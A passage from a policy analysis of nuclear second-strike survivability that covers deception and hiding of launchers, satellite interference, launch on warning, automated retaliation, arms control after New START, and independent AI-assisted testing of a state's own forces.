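Staged training data are the worst in this respect. A careful attacker would test its software against thousands of peacetime sightings before relying on it. If the defender had staged those sightings, the software could pass every test and then fail in war. The defender would have saved its launchers but encouraged the attack. Suppose the attacker puts its chance of success at 95 per cent when it is really 10 per cent. By the break-even formula for a first strike, ignoring up-front costs, it would attack for a prize worth as little as a nineteenth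 of the damage from retaliation. If it knew its real chance of success, it would attack only for a prize worth at least nine times that damage.

False signals can cause the same trouble if they match what a rival expects to find. Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, simulate a way to make a car's camera and lidar both detect the same nonexistent object. Suppose a rival knows that a country has 20 launchers and has found 15. Five convincing phantom launchers would bring its count to 20, and it might stop searching. With 15 phantoms, it would have 30 candidates and would know that at least ten were false.

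A defender that wants to deter should therefore create more contradictions than a rival can resolve. Insight Turkey reports that Geist calls this "engineered multistability", meaning situations with several reasonable explanations, none of which anyone can quickly confirm. The defender can add to the doubt by letting the rival discover, some months later, that a few of its past detections were wrong. Each disclosure uses up a trick, but it also reduces the rival's trust in its other detections. Secret measures, such as decoys the rival doesn't know about, are only insurance in case deterrence fails. A government should be most reluctant to use secret measures that make a rival's tests look better than they are.

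### Interference that looks like an attack

A defender benefits when a rival is unsure where its launchers are, but it is dangerous for the rival to be unsure whether an attack has begun. A country about to launch a disarming strike would have good reason to blind its target first, so a rival whose satellites suddenly stop working may suspect that such a strike is coming, even if the defender only wanted to hide a convoy.

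In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American missile attack. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* recounts how the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning to be a malfunction and reported it as one. He might have found that judgment harder if someone had been interfering with Soviet satellites at the time. Blinding one kind of sensor would also remove the cross-check that American procedure requires. Interference is therefore especially risky against a country that relies on launch on warning.

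A defender can reduce the risk by leaving early-warning satellites alone and interfering only with those that search for launchers. But officers on the other side would have to work out within minutes which satellites had failed and why. Sparing the early-warning satellites may also become harder as the Pentagon puts large numbers of both kinds into low orbit.

Interference is also less alarming when it is more common. Suppose a rival's leaders see a 1 per cent chance that an attack will begin on a given day of a crisis, and believe that nine in ten attacks would open with interference. If the defender interferes on one ordinary day in 1,000, an episode should raise their estimate to about 90 per cent. If it interferes on one ordinary day in 20, the estimate should rise to 15 per cent, and if it interferes on one in five, to about 4 per cent.

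Regular jamming near launcher bases would therefore be safer than suddenly starting to jam in a crisis, but it would give the rival's engineers more practice at overcoming it. Keating's plan to keep the equipment in storage would deny them that practice, but jamming would then start suddenly in a crisis. That plan makes sense for protecting airfields in a conventional war but could be dangerous around nuclear forces. A government should accept some loss of surprise and make local, occasional jamming a normal part of its exercises. Altered appearances and false radio traffic carry less risk, because they leave the rival's satellites working.

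Interference also makes arms control harder. Past treaties between Washington and Moscow, including New START, barred each side from interfering with the satellites the other used to check compliance, but that protection ended when New START expired.

### Attacking the satellites

Destroying the satellites is the most extreme option. Unlike jamming, it cannot be reversed, and the debris can damage the defender's own satellites and those of countries outside the dispute. A rival would probably see it as the start of a war.

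Destroying satellites also achieves less than it used to. When surveillance depended on a few large satellites, losing one left a long gap in coverage. Suppose a large constellation leaves gaps of only three minutes, and the defender destroys half of it. If the remaining satellites are evenly spaced, the gaps grow to six minutes. By Li's formula, the attacker would then need about 16 warheads for each moving launcher instead of 12. Destroying two-thirds of the satellites would raise the number to about 22.

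Shooting down radar satellites would be expensive for the defender. An American SM-3 Block IIA interceptor costs nearly $30 million, three to six times as much as one of ICEYE's small radar satellites. Setting off a nuclear weapon in orbit would require fewer interceptors, but it would also damage the rival's early-warning satellites and the defender's own. Governments can lengthen gaps in coverage more cheaply and safely with tunnels, which leave the rival's warning system intact.

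## Comparing these options with bigger arsenals, faster launch and arms limits

A government that fears losing its ability to strike back after a nuclear attack could also build more weapons, prepare to launch them sooner, or negotiate limits on whatever threatens them. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) expect that a state worried about a rival's AI may add silos, put more missiles on vehicles or adopt launch on warning. The table compares the main alternatives to hiding and deception.

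| Option | Gain in survivability | Effect on a crisis | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| More warheads on existing missiles | each survivor can do more damage, but no more missiles survive | worse for silos, which become more valuable targets | the rival loads more warheads too |
| More silos | large until the rival adds warheads | depends on warheads per missile | more warheads, better missile defence |
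| Launch on warning | could save most silo missiles, if warning comes early enough | much worse | weapons that arrive faster, attacks on warning sensors |
| Automated retaliation | protects the order to fire, not the weapons | much worse | copying, bluffing, cyberattacks |
| Poseidon and similar weapons | helps against missile defence, not against a first strike | small, because they are slow | coastal defences |
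| Limits on submarine hunting | large for fleets near home | better | secret violations |
| Limits on satellite interference | protects warning, but may expose launchers | better | disputes over which satellites count |
| Limits on AI in command networks | none directly | better, if states comply | promises that nobody can check |

### More launchers or better hiding

Suppose a country has 100 launchers, of which 20 per cent would survive an attack. Its rival then buys better sensors, which cut that share to 10 per cent. The country can get back to 20 surviving launchers by doubling its force or by hiding the launchers it already has.

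| Situation | Launchers | Share surviving | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Rival improves its sensors | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Country adds 100 launchers | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Country hides its launchers better instead | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Rival's sensors halve survival again, and the country adds more launchers | 400 | 5% | 20 |

Both responses restore the second strike, but the first doubles the number of launchers the rival faces. With one warhead each, those launchers could attack 200 targets in a first strike instead of 100. If the rival improves its sensors again, the country needs 400 launchers to restore its second strike again.

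The example assumes that the rival has enough weapons to attack every launcher it finds. If it had enough for only 100 targets, the second hundred launchers would escape attack and 110 in total would survive. Adding launchers therefore helps a great deal until the rival buys more weapons, which it probably would.

### Does hiding provoke less?

Nets and tunnels are purely defensive, but some equipment that protects missile submarines can also be used against a rival's. An attack submarine that escorts friendly missile submarines can also hunt enemy ones, and a drone that watches for intruders can follow a submarine leaving port. Location is the best guide to the purpose of such equipment. Seabed sensors outside a country's own naval base threaten few foreign missile submarines, but the same sensors outside a rival's base, or in a strait its submarines must use, would worry any navy.

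Secrecy is a more general problem, because planners who cannot count a force tend to assume the worst. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, recall that in 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency expected China to have more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 1999 it expected more than 460 by 2020, but the Pentagon's figure for 2020 was in the low 200s. If a country has 100 hidden launchers and a rival knows only that the number is between 100 and 200, the rival may prepare for 200. Hiding the launchers would then provoke the rival as much as doubling the force. A country can avoid much of this problem by declaring how many launchers it has while keeping their locations secret.

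A rival that wants to limit the damage from a nuclear war will also dislike the 20 survivors no matter how the country restored them. If the country hides its forces better, the rival may respond with more satellites and underwater drones, which is still an arms race but adds no warheads. Hiding is the less provocative option if the country reveals its totals and keeps its guard sensors close to home.

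### China's build-up

China has done a great deal of both. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) puts its arsenal at about 290 warheads in 2019, less than half the present 620. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 by 2030, although it found that production slowed in 2025. Besides the 320 silos in its new desert fields, China is adding 30 for older liquid-fuelled missiles.

Zhang, who draws on Chinese-language sources, attributes China's nuclear build-up to a change of adversary. In the 1980s China's leaders judged their force sufficient once it could hit Soviet cities, and they stopped producing material for warheads. That force could barely threaten the United States, with which China was then on friendly terms. After 2011 China began to treat the United States as its chief rival, and it settled the scale of the new force during military reforms in 2015 and 2016. Zhang thinks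 the strongest motive was fear that American counterforce weapons and missile defences could defeat a small arsenal, and that the final size of the force will depend heavily on which of these the United States builds.

Some American officials believe instead that China wants parity with the United States, or the weapons to coerce its neighbours. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found international experts divided over whether China's motives are defensive or more ambitious. Kristensen and colleagues see no evidence that China will reach parity, since even the Pentagon's highest projection, 1,500 warheads by 2035, is less than half the current American stockpile. They suspect several motives, including national prestige. Zhang's account fits the timing well, but a force built to survive could also make Chinese leaders bolder in a conflict over Taiwan. Zhao (2026) argues in *Untangling the Nuclear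 Knot* that widening gaps in perception influence the nuclear relationship more than deliberate design does.

The silos would protect China mainly by using up American warheads. Aiming two at each of the 320 silos would take 640 warheads, more than a third of those the United States has deployed. The Belfer Center's brief gives one warhead a 90 per cent chance of success against a hardened silo, so about three of the 320 missiles would survive such an attack. The silos are also too far inland for American conventional cruise missiles to reach.

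How China's new silos would affect a crisis depends on how many warheads each missile carries. An attacker that uses two warheads to destroy a missile carrying one loses more warheads than it destroys, but it comes out ahead if the missile carries five. China's older DF-5B can carry up to five, while Kristensen and colleagues expect the new silos to hold missiles of the DF-31 family, most of which probably carry one. They add that a larger force could make Chinese leaders less anxious about its survival and less likely to overreact.

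The build-up has already strengthened calls for more American weapons. The quickest way to expand the arsenal would be to load more warheads onto existing missiles. A fully loaded American submarine, with 160 warheads instead of about 88, would do more damage if it survived but would be no harder to find. New missiles take much longer. Losey (*US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile*, 2026) reports that the replacement for America's silo missiles is still years away.

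### Launch on warning

An attacker cannot destroy a missile that has already left its silo. A country with many silos might therefore save most of its missiles by launching on warning, at far less cost than building new submarines.

The gain from faster launch depends on a few minutes. If an alert reaches China's commanders four minutes after an enemy launch, and its leaders take another 15 minutes to assess it and order retaliation (the minimum, in Pimpale's view), Chinese missiles would leave their silos 19 minutes after the enemy's launch. They would escape missiles fired from the United States, which take about half an hour to arrive, but not a missile from a submarine 4,000 kilometres away, which takes 14 minutes in Li's calculations. A rival could therefore respond by moving its submarines closer, which would leave China's leaders even less time.

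Launch on warning risks a mistaken launch. Suppose a country has one serious false alarm every five years, and its leaders have a 1 per cent chance of believing it and firing. Over 30 years, the chance of an accidental nuclear war is about 6 per cent. If two rivals both relied on launch on warning and had the same odds, the chance would be about 11 per cent. Nobody knows the real odds, but even a small annual risk adds up over the life of a missile.

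AI might give leaders more time to think by checking sensor data faster. The specialists Shaw and colleagues interviewed saw greater confidence in warnings as one of the main benefits of new technology. But Su and colleagues point out that there have been too few nuclear crises to train such software well. Fear of missing a real attack could also lead officials to accept more false alarms.

The Pentagon believes that China is working towards launch on warning, which Chinese writers call "early warning counterstrike". Liang (2026) reports in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* that China launched several long-range missiles in quick succession in a December 2024 test, as it might during an attack. In November 2025 the Chinese government announced that it was improving its early warning and "rapid response", and repeated its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Kristensen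 and colleagues describe a 2021 exercise in which officers told a missile battalion that an enemy strike would destroy it in five minutes. Its commander fired from where he was instead of evacuating, although it is unclear from the Chinese account whether the unit had a nuclear role.

Kristensen and colleagues do not think this proves a formal change of policy. China might want to disperse its forces and fire quickly in a crisis without launching on warning alone, and most of its warheads still seem to be in storage. Recent corruption scandals in its missile force may also make its leaders reluctant to keep warheads on missiles in peacetime. Gorgoń (2026), in *Launch on warning*, argues that China's sensors and chain of command are better evidence of its doctrine than the number of warheads. That is a sensible test, but even with good satellites China cannot retaliate with missiles that have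 no warheads on them. China is acquiring the means to launch on warning, and the clearest sign that it had adopted the practice would be warheads on most of its silo missiles in peacetime.

Neighbouring countries have far less time to assess an incoming missile than China and the United States do. In May 2025 India attacked a Pakistani air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres with BrahMos cruise missiles. According to Su and colleagues, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. No leader could weigh that decision in so little time, so a government facing it may be tempted to leave it to a machine.

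### Automated retaliation

A "dead hand" system automates the order to retaliate. This protects the order but not the weapons, so it does little for a state whose missiles would not survive an attack. A state with survivable missiles can protect the order in other ways, such as the sealed letters of instruction that Britain keeps on its missile submarines.

A government could also use automation to make a threat more believable. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested this with more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO intervenes. Some participants read that a computer would launch the attack automatically if Russian sensors detected an intervention, and the rest read that people would control the attack.

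Automation made members of the public 13 percentage points more likely to believe that Russia would carry out its threat. It made members of parliament nine points more likely to support backing down, but on average they did not find the automated threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates when they could not bargain with the machine.

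The result for the public is stronger than the one for politicians. If the politicians were split into two equal groups of about 50, a simple comparison would have a margin of error of up to 20 points, so a nine-point difference could easily be due to chance. The survey also told participants that the system existed. A real government would have to convince its rivals of that without revealing the software, and they would have good reason to suspect a bluff. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge these problems and call the effects modest.

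The risk of an accidental launch depends on what triggers the system and how long it stays on. If serious false alarms happened once every five years and the system fired at each one, leaving it on permanently would lead to an accidental launch within five years on average. Switching it on for one month would carry a risk of about 1.7 per cent. The Soviet Perimeter system had more safeguards, as it reportedly required nuclear explosions before a launch and left the last step to a human crew. A machine that attacked whenever it detected NATO troops would have neither safeguard.

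Schwartz and Horowitz expect automation to appeal most to states that fear losing their leaders in a surprise attack or are losing a conventional war. They consider a stronger second strike the surest protection for countries facing such threats. A stronger second strike would also give a state less reason to automate. If one country built a dead hand, another would probably respond with its own, and the two systems could turn one false alarm into a full exchange before anyone intervened.

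### Poseidon and other new weapons

Russia's Poseidon is a nuclear-powered underwater drone designed to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. President Putin announced it in 2018, but little reliable public information exists about its speed, range or readiness. Schwartz and Horowitz list underwater drones among the Russian weapons meant to get around missile defences, along with nuclear-powered cruise missiles and hypersonic glide vehicles, which manoeuvre through the atmosphere at very high speed.

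Russia's Poseidon underwater drones would help if American missile defenses became good enough to intercept the few Russian missiles left after a first strike, but they would not help Russia's forces survive that strike. The drones need submarines or bases to launch them, and an attacker would try to destroy those along with the rest of Russia's nuclear forces. A drone moving fast enough to outrun its pursuers would also make a lot of noise.

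Poseidon is poorly suited to a surprise attack. At 100 km/h, it would need 50 hours to travel 5,000 kilometres, which would give the target ample time to retaliate with its own missiles. That makes it less threatening in a crisis than a new missile near the border. But because it is so slow, a drone launched early in a war might arrive after a ceasefire, and a signal to call it back might not reach it. Opponents would probably respond with the coastal sonar and torpedoes that Pimpale describes. Russia would be guarding against missile defences that do not yet exist, and adding decoys to its existing missiles would probably be cheaper.

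Other countries are considering more familiar additions. Pakistan has worked on putting several warheads on its medium-range missiles, partly because of India's missile defences. This would help surviving missiles get through, but it would put more warheads at risk on each launcher. Su and colleagues describe a 2024 report from the Lawrence Livermore laboratory that recommends road-mobile missiles for the United States, in case new sensors expose its submarines. These would add a second line of protection, because sensors that could find submarines would not find missiles on lorries. But they would take years to build, and the government would have to overcome public opposition to nuclear missiles on American roads.

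### Arms control after New START

When New START expired in February 2026, the United States and Russia reportedly had a handshake agreement to do nothing drastic for six months while they discussed a successor (Lewis and Stein, 2026, *(Just Like) New START is Over*). Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's main limits for a time, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's review of those six months, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In September, Kimball wrote that the Trump administration had not engaged constructively with Russia or China on nuclear weapons.

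Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They agreed that nobody could win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no date for it, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). They announced no arms-control talks. China has always refused three-way talks on reductions, because it has far fewer weapons than the other two and wants them to cut first.

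Hiding also protects mobile launchers less when warheads are not limited. If an attacker needs 12 warheads to cover every road that one moving launcher could have reached, the 1,770 warheads the United States has deployed could cover about 147 launchers, and twice as many warheads could cover 295. A cap on warheads therefore protects mobile launchers without requiring either side to reveal where they are. This gives China a good reason to care about a treaty it has refused to join.

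### Limits on hunting, interference and AI

States could also limit activities that threaten each other's ability to retaliate. No public agreement restricts submarine hunting, but in Stefanick's example, halving the number of hunters would roughly double the time needed to find five missile submarines, from 287 days to about 570. Cutting the submarines' noise to a quarter would have the same effect.

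A ban on hunting missile submarines in agreed waters near a rival's bases would be the easiest to verify, because the defender already has sensors there. Nobody could verify a ban in the open ocean. Washington has a strong reason to refuse, since the same waters would also shelter Chinese warships and attack submarines during a war over Taiwan. Russia and China would need to offer something in return, such as limits on missiles or on trailing British, French and American submarines. A less ambitious promise not to follow missile submarines in peacetime would still make a sudden attack harder to prepare.

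New START's ban on interfering with the satellites used to check compliance is a model for protecting early-warning satellites. A ban that covered all satellites would also protect those that search for mobile launchers, so a country that relied on jamming them would be unlikely to sign. That country would give up much less under a ban that covered only warning satellites, and this narrower ban would reduce the risk that either side mistook jamming for the start of an attack. A government would know when its own satellite had failed, but might struggle to prove who was responsible.

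Governments have made more diplomatic progress on limiting AI in command networks. In 2022 Britain, France and the United States submitted a joint paper on responsible practices for nuclear powers. In November 2024 China and the United States agreed that people must stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) calls this agreement a valuable but modest first step. Su and colleagues find that governments still have not defined which actions must stay under human control. Kimball proposes technical talks on automatic "firebreaks" that would stop AI systems from taking steps towards nuclear escalation, as well as regular reports on how armed forces use AI in nuclear operations.

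Such promises could make a mistaken launch less likely, but they do not help launchers survive an attack. Nobody can inspect another country's command software without learning how to attack it, so the promises' value depends on whether each side wants to keep its own leaders in control. Most leaders probably do. At Shenzhen, Trump said that he and Xi agreed on the value of guardrails for AI. The summit produced little else, so this may be the easiest place to start.

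### Should a strong state seek a counterforce advantage?

Whether rivals feel they need any of these options depends partly on how hard the strongest state tries to be able to destroy their weapons. Supporters of damage limitation want to be able to save some American cities in a nuclear war. They also argue, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026), that an American advantage in long-range forces makes threats to use smaller nuclear weapons more believable, and so deters enemies from escalating a regional conflict.

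In a 2016 article, *Should the United States Reject MAD?*, Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter argued that the United States should give up trying to limit damage by pursuing this advantage over China. ("MAD" stands for mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked.) They argued that China could preserve its ability to retaliate, so the United States would gain little protection and little extra power to defend its allies. The attempt, they said, would also worsen relations with China and give its leaders more reason to escalate early in a conventional war.

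In the example of 100 launchers, better American sensors would reduce the survivors from 20 to 10, which could save many lives if war came. But if the same sensors raised the chance of war from 1 per cent to more than 2 per cent, the expected loss would increase. And once the rival had hidden its launchers better or built another 100, the United States would face 20 survivors again, and perhaps a larger arsenal.

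Events since 2016 have mostly supported Glaser and Fetter. China has expanded its force, and if Zhang is right about its motives, American counterforce and missile defences are among the main causes. Supporters of these capabilities can reply that China might have expanded anyway, which is hard to test. They can also argue that giving up the advantage would make allies doubt American protection. That objection is serious, but the advantage is a weak basis for reassuring allies because China can cancel it by building more silos.

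The Pentagon may be moving towards their position. According to the Arms Control Association, NBC News reported in August 2026 that a review of nuclear strategy would place less emphasis on damage limitation. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said that since both America and China have nuclear weapons, neither can "absolutely dominate". The change could remove one reason to expand America's long-range forces. But the review would also give smaller nuclear weapons a larger role in regional wars, and the Arms Control Association asks whether the United States would then rely more on threats to use nuclear weapons first.

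The case for a counterforce advantage is strongest against North Korea, which has few long-range missiles and cannot match American spending. But the radar satellites and interceptors that would find and stop North Korean missiles also work against Chinese ones, so China will take them into account when it decides how many missiles to build.

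## Choosing a mix and checking that it works

A government that buys nets, decoys, jammers and quieter submarines separately may find that one spy or one new sensor defeats most of them. It can reduce that risk by working in this order:

1. Name the force that must survive, the attack it must survive, and how long it must last.
2. Find the weakest link between that force and a completed retaliation.
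3. Choose measures that would fail for different reasons.
4. Test them against the best hunters available.
5. Set dates for review, and list the events that would bring a review forward.

The first step can improve a force at almost no cost. Until 1968, American missile submarines in the Atlantic had orders to put continuous radio reception first, readiness to fire second and staying undetected third. Rozmus explains in *SSBN Security* that early war plans called for firing everything at once, so receiving orders promptly mattered most. Then Defense Secretary Robert McNamara began judging deterrence by the ability to retaliate after a surprise attack, and the Navy put staying undetected first. Captains no longer had to limit their speed and heading so much to maintain radio reception.

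The kind of attack matters too. The Navy had planned only for a surprise attack in peacetime. When analysts first studied a long conventional war, in 1985 and 1986, they found potentially serious weaknesses in how the submarines operated, and the Navy had to write new procedures.

For the second step, suppose a weapon has a 95 per cent chance of surviving, its orders have a 60 per cent chance of arriving, and its missile has a 90 per cent chance of getting through. The chance of retaliation is then 51 per cent. Better hiding that raised survival to 99 per cent would increase the chance of retaliation only to 53 per cent, while better communications that gave orders a 90 per cent chance of arriving would increase it to 77 per cent.

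For the third step, planners can imagine one event at a time and cross out every measure it would defeat. The event might be an informer at headquarters, near-continuous radar coverage or a month of conventional war. An informer who knew the hiding places would defeat nets, radio silence and irregular routes. If any event leaves nothing on the list, the mix is too narrow.

### A large state with submarines in the open ocean

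Suppose a state has silos, bombers and 12 missile submarines, eight of which are on patrol in the open ocean. Its government wants at least two submarines to survive. A rival has a 20 per cent chance of destroying each boat, and a separate 2 per cent chance of having secretly found a way to detect the whole class. These odds are invented, and the 20 per cent figure is generous to the rival.

If the attacks on different boats succeed or fail independently, the chance that fewer than two survive is below 0.01 per cent. Almost all the danger comes from the 2 per cent chance of a secret breakthrough, which more patrols would not reduce. Silos and bombers with an even chance of retaliating would halve that danger to 1 per cent, as would a research programme that found and fixed half of the weaknesses behind such breakthroughs before the rival could use them.

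The US Navy has a programme of this kind, and it is cheap. The Department of the Navy's *FY 2027 President's Budget* (2026) requests $65.9 million for it. At that rate, the price of the first Columbia submarine would pay for about 130 years of research. According to the U.S. Navy's *SSBN Security Tech Program* (2015), the programme cost $30.7 million in fiscal year 2014, less than half the 2027 request before adjusting for inflation.

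This state should therefore maintain its submarines well, have several ways of sending them orders, protect its ports and keep looking for its own weaknesses. The United States is already doing some of this. DefenseScoop's *Navy launches next-gen undersea security initiative* (2026) describes a search for prototypes that could protect submarines and bases from drone swarms, AI-enabled surveillance and attempts to fool security networks. Submarine decoys and ocean escorts would add little.

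The state gives up constant contact with its submarines, and a submarine that patrols alone has no help nearby if an enemy finds it. The state also puts many of its weapons in a few submarines. Wolfe (2026) told Congress that submarine missiles carry more than two-thirds of deployed American warheads. The share is nearer 55 per cent in Kristensen and Korda's figures, probably because they also count weapons at bomber bases.

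### A smaller state with launchers and a few submarines

Suppose a state has 40 mobile launchers and three submarines, with one at sea. Its rival has much better satellites. The state's government believes one surviving launcher or submarine would be enough to deter an attack, but in peacetime it keeps all its launchers in garrison and their warheads in central storage. A surprise attack could destroy both the launchers and the warheads, so the state should fix this first.

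The table assumes that the rival is certain to destroy everything in garrison or in port and has a 70 per cent chance of sinking the submarine at sea. Each row adds to the one before.

| Situation | Chance that the rival destroys everything |
|---|---|
| All launchers in garrison | 70% |
| Ten armed launchers always dispersed, each with a 90% chance of being destroyed | 24% |
| Tunnels and decoys cut that 90% to 70% | 2% |
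| A 10% chance that an informer reveals every launcher's position | 9% |
| Guard sensors near home halve the danger to the submarine | 4% |

Planners who allow for an informer have a strong reason to protect the submarine, because someone who knows where the launchers are may know nothing about the submarine's patrols. Without an informer, the risk in the third row is so low that protecting the submarine looks unnecessary.

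The two states need different mixes of investments because the larger one mainly faces a single unlikely disaster, while the smaller one faces several quite likely dangers.

| | Large state | Smaller state |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest links | ports, communications, a flaw shared by every boat | garrisons, warhead stores, informers |
| First purchases | maintenance, port defence, radio links, detection research | regular armed rotation, tunnels, decoys |
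| Insurance | silos and bombers | a guarded submarine near home |
| What it gives up | constant contact with its boats, wider spread of its warheads | the safety of stored warheads, ships and aircraft needed elsewhere |

The smaller state's trade-off is harder to accept because ten armed launchers would always be at risk of accidents and theft. A government that doubts its own security forces might reasonably keep its warheads in storage, even though that makes a second strike less certain.

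### The Navy's search for its own weaknesses

In the late 1960s a Pentagon task force could not judge how vulnerable American missile submarines were, because too little was known about the physics of detection. In October 1968 John Foster, the Pentagon's research chief, proposed a separate budget for the problem. Rozmus's *SSBN Security Part 2* recounts that Foster worried that people who worked on both hunting and hiding submarines would come to favour one over the other, and wanted partly separate teams to compete. The Navy chose the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) to lead the research, partly because it had never worked on hunting submarines.

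The team studied what the laws of physics would let a hunter detect, not just what Soviet equipment could detect. *APL's Submarine Security Program* (Holmboe and Seymour) describes how, for each trace a submarine might leave, researchers listed what they did not know, then studied it in theory, in the laboratory and at sea. If a threat proved feasible, they worked on countermeasures or new tactics. Otherwise they wrote up the result and stopped, though they often returned to the idea later.

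Nobody considered a promising technology fully investigated until the team had tried it at full scale at sea, and some projects took ten years or more. Models were not enough because scientists have usually not measured the ocean's physical processes well, and sometimes do not understand them (Newhall and Myles-Tochko, 2002).

The programme found that periscope routines, certain sounds and some substances in the wake could give a submarine away, and the Navy introduced countermeasures for each. Radar tests of a floating antenna also changed how crews used it.

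The Navy also checked real patrols. It held exercises at random, and often enough to draw statistical conclusions. Intelligence analysts reconstructed the track of every patrol and looked for Soviet ships, submarines or aircraft that had come near it. According to Rozmus, they found attempts to hunt American submarines but none that succeeded, and the Navy ended these checks after the Soviet Union collapsed. McHugh's *The "fine print" of America's strategic insurance policy* describes later work, including a report to each crew on its own habits and studies of whether patrol patterns had become predictable.

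These accounts come from people who worked on the programme, and most of its results are secret. Rozmus says that several outside reviews, including one by the CIA, did not refute its conclusions. But he admits that the programme "completely overlooked" what a spy could do with secret data about the submarines' operations. John Walker, who spied for the Soviet Union, had spent three years in the submarine operations centre in Norfolk.

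The research also helped the United States hunt other countries' submarines. In the 1970s APL realised that very long lines of towed microphones might offset the quieting of American missile submarines, and it built one to test this. *SURTASS Twinline* (Henrick, 2018) describes how the results led to a fleet of American surveillance ships that could detect quieter submarines from farther away. According to Johns Hopkins APL's *Submarine Survivability Program*, a sister programme now studies the stealth of attack submarines, and its findings influence the design of new ones. A rival therefore has some reason to see such research as part of an arms race, even if its main purpose is defensive.

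### Hunting one's own forces with AI

In 1996 Rozmus asked whether computers that could handle huge amounts of data might shrink the area where a submarine could be hiding enough for hunters to search it. The programme had first tried to answer this in the mid-1970s. A government can now test it by having an independent team use the best available AI to try to find the country's own submarines and launchers.

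Using two teams would reveal more than using one. The first should get only data a rival could buy or collect from outside, while the second should also get the plans a well-placed spy might steal. If only the second team succeeds, the force is relying on the secrecy of its plans. Rozmus suggested the demanding goal of operating so that a rival with every patrol order would learn no more than it could by watching the port.

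The government knows where its forces were, so it can check every answer. The first thing to test at sea is AI for analysing passive sonar, the one new technology that Sanchez expects to improve detection. Whenever better software appears, the team can run it on recordings of past patrols to see whether it detects boats that older programs missed. It can do the same for launchers with stored satellite images. Reusing old data is much cheaper than a sea trial, but it cannot show what a new type of sensor would have recorded.

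A clean test record is weaker evidence that a submarine can stay hidden than it seems. If the team fails to find a submarine in 20 independent trials, the government can be 95 per cent confident only that the chance of detection per trial is below about 14 per cent. After 60 trials without a detection, that limit falls to about 5 per cent. Both limits apply only to the methods the team tried.

The team should not report to the commander of the force it is testing, who has an interest in a good result. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Williams calls for independent, periodic reviews in every nuclear-armed country, and warns that older reviews assumed people could adequately test the technology, which may no longer be true. The reviews Williams proposes are meant to prevent accidental or unauthorised use, but the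 same arrangement would suit tests of survivability.

Secrecy is the main difficulty. A report on how the team found the country's launchers would be extremely useful to an attacker, and so would an AI model trained on the launchers' movements. The government would have to keep both on isolated computers and let few people see them, so fewer people could spot the team's mistakes.

### Convincing a rival without showing how

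Stefanick points out that a country has to convince its adversary, as well as itself, that its submarines would survive. But explaining how the submarines avoid detection would show the adversary what to work on to find them.

*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017) examines this dilemma for military secrets in general. In the 1960s the United States hid its success in tracking Soviet missile submarines because the Soviet Union could have made them quieter if it had known. A spy ring revealed the secret, and the United States needed years to recover some of the tracking ability it had lost.

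Green and Long suggest that governments hide a capability that is irreplaceable and easy for the rival to counter. Governments can reveal one that has substitutes if the rival is likely to respond slowly. After the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, for example, the United States revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air-defence radio. Other sources could provide similar intelligence, and changing the Soviet communications would have been slow and expensive. Green and Long reach a similar conclusion in *Conceal or Reveal* about when states signal secret capabilities in peacetime.

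A government can also show what a capability does while hiding how it works. Green and Long think the United States did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, by letting Moscow learn that the aircraft worked while feeding it misleading technical details. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter stealth aircraft. Parts of this story rest on allegations, and the Soviet Union might have struggled to counter stealth even without the deception.

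Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, supports this approach and adds that crews cannot practise realistically with a system they must keep completely secret. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, notes that partial disclosure can also lead a rival to waste money on countermeasures. But Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*, debate the further risk that revealed technology will spread.

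The table applies Green and Long's two questions to ways of protecting nuclear forces.

| Measure | Hard to replace? | Cheap to counter once known? | What to reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine patrols | yes | no | yearly totals, but not dates or areas |
| Tunnels and decoys | no | no, if there are enough | that they exist, but not which are real or occupied |
| Backup routes for orders | partly | some are | that there are several |
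| A flaw in a rival's software | yes | yes | nothing |

A state hiding its weapons has an easier task than a rival trying to show it can find them, because the hiding state only has to leave the rival in doubt. The American programme does this well. The Navy publishes the programme's budget, and Rozmus and McHugh list dozens of its research topics, but the countermeasures remain secret. A rival can see that the United States has looked hard for weaknesses, but not how it fixed them.

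Such claims cannot fully solve the problem, since a state with a vulnerable force has every reason to make them too. Decades of patrols and sea trials are harder to fake than a speech, but a smaller state may have neither. It could show foreign observers one tunnel that it could do without and leave them unsure how many others it has.

### Signs that the mix is failing

A force can become vulnerable long before outsiders notice. American submarines followed Soviet ones so closely that they collided with them at least three times in 1970 alone. Yet *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* quotes the physicist Richard Garwin, who later thought it "inconceivable" that a navy could secretly trail a whole fleet for long. The table lists four warning signs.

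| Sign | Precedent | First response |
|---|---|---|
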